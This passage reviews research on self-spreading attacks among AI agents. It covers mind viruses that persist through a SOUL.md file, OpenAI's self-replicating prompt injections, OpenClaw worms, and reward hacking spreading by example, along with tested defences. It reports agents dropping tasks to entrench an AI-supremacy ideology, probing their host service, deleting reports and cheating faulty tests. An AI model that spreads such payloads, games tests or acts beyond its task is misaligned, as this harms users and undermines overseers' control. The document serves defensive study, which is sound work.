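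*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives results for false-memory "vaccines" against attacks that travel as text, which Peigné and colleagues tested on seven agents in a simulated chemical laboratory. The system avoided disaster in 76.7% of cases without a defence, 83.3% when the memories showed only a refusal, and 90% when they also included warning colleagues. The agents remained about as willing to accept unusual but harmless requests. Like FLP, *INFA-Guard* (2026) tries to restore infected agents, but it replaces the agents that started the attack. Its tests covered prompt injection and attacks through tools and memory. Neither these two defences nor Lee and Tiwari's LLM Tagging would necessarily stop Agent Smith's image.

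## Tests on realistic agents and evidence from deployed systems

By 2026, AI agents were writing software in teams and posting on their own social network, so researchers could test whether anything spreads among agents that resemble those people use. The most detailed test is *Mind Viruses*, published in August 2026 by Vassilis Papadopoulos, McNair Shah, Sam Zimmerman and Jack Lindsey. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. All four belong to the AI company Anthropic or its fellowship programme, which is relevant because some of Anthropic's Claude models did well in the study, although another was among the easier models to infect.

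Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish mind viruses, which have to persuade agents, from attacks that spread through stored memories, where "the architecture does the copying". They put Agent Smith, Morris II and Prompt Infection in the second group. The description fits Agent Smith well, except that they call the memory shared, whereas each of Gu and colleagues' agents had its own album. It fits Morris II and Prompt Infection less well, because in those attacks the model itself had to reproduce the malicious text. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect persuasion to matter more as developers close off the easier routes.

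### A coding team of six

In the first of their two designs, six agents worked on a shared software project. They took tasks from a queue, used the same files and could send one another private messages. One agent could only send messages, and its system prompt (the instructions given to a model before any other input) gave it a belief and a drive to spread it. The belief was a love of whales, advocacy for AI welfare, the supremacy of one country, or the supremacy of AI over humans. The researchers found the wording by automated trial and error.

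They judged infection by what each agent wrote in its private memory file. At the end of a run, the agents were told that they would soon lose their context (the running record of the session) and had one last turn to save what mattered to them. A language model then scored each file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which required the agent itself to advocate the belief, counted as infection. This measure misses agents that take up a belief without writing it down. DeepSeek V3.2 saved nothing in the AI welfare runs, apparently because it was unable to, so its result there is not evidence of resistance.

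The AI supremacy message infected DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless beliefs spread more widely. The Haiku agents rejected AI supremacy but adopted a belief in whale welfare, and in one run they began writing software to translate whale calls. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy dropped their tasks and wrote scripts to keep the ideology in place. Seriously harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent a network request aimed at the cloud service that hosted it.

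The team's layout also made a large difference. When the first agent could message everyone, it did much of the spreading itself, which is closer to broadcasting than to an epidemic. When it could reach only one other agent, which could reach the rest, few agents adopted the belief because the message usually failed at the second step. The researchers had developed their messages on the first layout, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the result agrees with Men and colleagues' finding that sparse networks hold back text attacks.

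### A chain of agents that lose their context

The second design tested whether a message could survive many handovers from one agent to another. Two agents, each with its own computing environment, could talk for ten turns, after which their context was erased and only their files remained. One file, SOUL.md, described the agent's character and goals, and the software inserted it into the system prompt whenever the agent started. The researchers took this arrangement from OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running autonomous agents. For most messages, an agent counted as infected if a judge model found the message in its files, along with instructions likely to make the agent spread it in its next conversation. Newly infected agents then met a new batch of clean ones, for as many as 20 handovers in the longest runs.

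Beliefs tended to change as agents passed them on. One message about American dominance became a remark about agents' dependence on Linux computers. Such messages could keep spreading after losing their original point. Messages that agents copied word for word kept their content better, so successful text came to behave more like Agent Smith's image.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested four messages that called for a specific action, ranging from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. All four spread on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and after a small early drop the infection rate stayed nearly constant from one handover to the next.

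The study's breakdown of failures allows a rough comparison with Agent Smith. Agents with the message in SOUL.md passed it on in 55% of meetings, and agents with it only in another file did so in 17%. Since 88% of infected agents were in the first group, the average is about 50%. An infected agent would therefore have to meet more than about two clean agents for the infection to grow.

Most of the gap between 55% and 17% comes from how often agents tried to spread the message. When the message was in SOUL.md, they tried in 77% of meetings, and 71% of those attempts succeeded. When it was elsewhere, they tried in about a third of meetings, and roughly 55% of attempts succeeded. The Agent Smith and Prompt Infection attacks both depended on controlling what agents retrieved from memory, and the same bottleneck appears here with newer models and a different kind of memory.

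Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the message in its SOUL.md, it removed the message and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, though less so when its SOUL.md was blank. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action messages as Haiku, so a model's general ability is a poor predictor of its resistance. The researchers developed the messages on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, and other models might be more vulnerable to messages made for them. They tried to develop messages against Sonnet 4.6 but failed.

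Agents with work to do spread the messages less, mostly because they lost track of them while working. Idle agents with no defined character were the most susceptible. This matters for interpreting the results because agents in the chain were usually activated with nothing to do except talk to whoever was connected.

### A warning in the system prompt

A short warning that self-spreading ideas exist, with an instruction to refuse any request to do something and pass it on, gave agents almost complete protection. None of the four action messages spread among warned agents. The researchers then tested more than 150 new messages against the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none travelled further than one agent. Often the warned agent persuaded its infected partner to clean its own files, so the protection spread too, rather like the cure image in Cowpox.

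This is encouraging, but the search covered one model and used a fairly simple method. A stronger automated attacker might do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its system for finding such weaknesses, succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a prompt injection test against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. The warning could also interfere with ordinary delegation, since agents sometimes have good reason to pass an instruction along. It would probably do little against Agent Smith, because it changes what an agent is willing to do, and the image's effect does not depend on that.

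### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of them at its peak. To study it safely, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy and had six agents fill it with posts. A clean agent then came across a malicious message in the newest post. For the infection to spread further, that agent had to save the message to its files, lose its context, and later write a post that infected the next reader.

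After long searches with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers found no message that infected a second agent through text alone, even when the message was harmless and the agents had a blank SOUL.md. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages. Agents that did take up a message tended to repost it in a weaker form, mixed with the philosophical themes that filled the rest of the site.

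A hybrid attack did somewhat better. Its installation script replaced an agent's SOUL.md with an infected version, so the agent did not have to copy anything itself. The attack spread one step about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4, and it failed with Haiku. The only attack that worked on the copied network therefore relied on automatic copying, which the researchers had set aside as a feature of earlier work. Automatic copying may reveal less about how agents influence each other, but it appears to spread attacks more reliably.

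The researchers also searched posts from the real Moltbook up to 18 March 2026. After removing one large spam campaign, they had about 700,000 posts. They filtered these by keyword and then with a model, which left about 2,000 apparent attempts at self-spreading by some 400 authors. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting in sync produced most of the traffic. A few other agents followed the request to repost, but activity soon died down when the seven stopped. Posts about a mock religion called Crustafarianism continued slightly longer than their main author's activity, though human owners who had heard of it may have helped.

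Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that probably no mind virus had spread successfully on Moltbook. This evidence shows what happened when people tried the idea on deployed agents rather than in a simulation. However, it covers only one network over a short period, and the search relied on recognisable wording, so it would have missed an adversarial image.

### OpenAI's self-replicating injections

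In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models were vulnerable to self-replicating prompts. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), GPT-Red found the weakness on 27 June. Agents copied the injections into emails, files and code comments. Most of the tests used internal models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and one set, run in the workplace chat service Slack, used GPT-5.5. In one case an agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the injection into a file.

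All of this happened with simulated tools, and OpenAI saw no effects outside them. Cross points out that the published examples show one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents. The Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, in *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), describes the email example as a cycle that keeps spreading. The injection would keep spreading if every later agent also complied, but the experiments in *Mind Viruses* show that a message can often fail at the second step.

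OpenAI said it published the finding because this type of attack was new. Morris II and Prompt Infection had both used self-replicating prompts in 2024, but it was new for a leading developer to disclose such a finding about its own recent models. In the email example, the injection spread because the reply quoted the whole original message, as email programs routinely do. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI now includes self-replication among the attacks it uses to train future models, and expects those models to resist it better.

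### OpenClaw and ChatGPT

Much of the recent concern about worms centres on OpenClaw, released in November 2025. In *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) list persistent memory among its core components and warn that weaknesses in one agent may spread to others as agents become more connected. Users can also install skills, which are add-ons written by other people. Wang and colleagues cite Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability. A second review, *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026), describes how an attack on one OpenClaw agent might reach connected services, but presents this as a plausible scenario, not an observed attack.

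Zhang and colleagues tested worms on the full OpenClaw software in *ClawWorm* (2026). According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, the worms spread through both conversations in messaging apps and malicious skills. These tests are stronger evidence about OpenClaw than the chain experiments, which used a simplified imitation of it, but they do not measure how often such attacks occur in ordinary use.

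A flaw in ChatGPT gives more direct evidence about a mass-market product. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that the security firm Radware found a way to abuse ChatGPT's connections to email and other apps through prompt injection, and that the possible results included worm-like spread. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025. The report establishes that a route for spread existed in a deployed product, but not how far an infection would have spread.

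### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without anyone planting an infectious image or prompt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave networks of 256 agents a programming problem with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

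A filter for malicious instructions would not have helped, because the agents were copying ordinary code that passed the test. But every agent followed the rules on the next problem. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid shows that some models follow bad examples, which is a different risk from an attacker taking over a whole population of agents with one file.

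### How far the realism criticism goes

Gu and colleagues have a good reply to the criticism that their simulation was unrealistic. They claimed only a proof of concept, and some features that looked artificial in early 2024 have since become common. Many agents now keep memories between sessions and exchange files. OpenClaw loads its SOUL.md file every time, and newer items do not push it out, so in that respect the file is a better hiding place than Agent Smith's album. Automatic copying also happens outside the simulation, since quoted emails and installation scripts copy material exactly.

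But this reply supports the general idea better than the specific attack. For the image to spread as it did in the simulation, a real system would have to select stored pictures by similarity and send them to other agents without any agent deciding to. The attacker would also need one image that controls models whose internals are secret. The studies of text attacks and copied cheating tested neither condition.

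Papadopoulos and colleagues also question whether attackers would bother with replication. On a site like Moltbook, where any post can reach any agent, flooding the site with posts may be easier than building something that replicates. In a team of coding agents that share one machine, taking over a single agent may be enough. Replication is most useful in sparse networks, where the target might be an agent inside a company that outsiders cannot contact, but spread is also hardest there. The argument applies to Agent Smith too, with the qualification that an infection that has reached many agents is hard to remove, because operators would have to reset most of them at once to keep it from coming back.

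Nobody appears to have repeated the image attack on a current frontier model. Cowpox and FLP reran it only on open models much older than those in *Mind Viruses*. The published tests on newer commercial models used text. Part of the reason is probably that companies keep these models' internals secret. A developer could run the test on its own model, or outside researchers could check whether an image prepared on open models also works on a closed one.

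A model that resists text-based attacks may still be vulnerable to adversarial images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the messages because it could read them and recognise a worm. An adversarial image can look like an ordinary photograph, so a model may see no sign of an attack.
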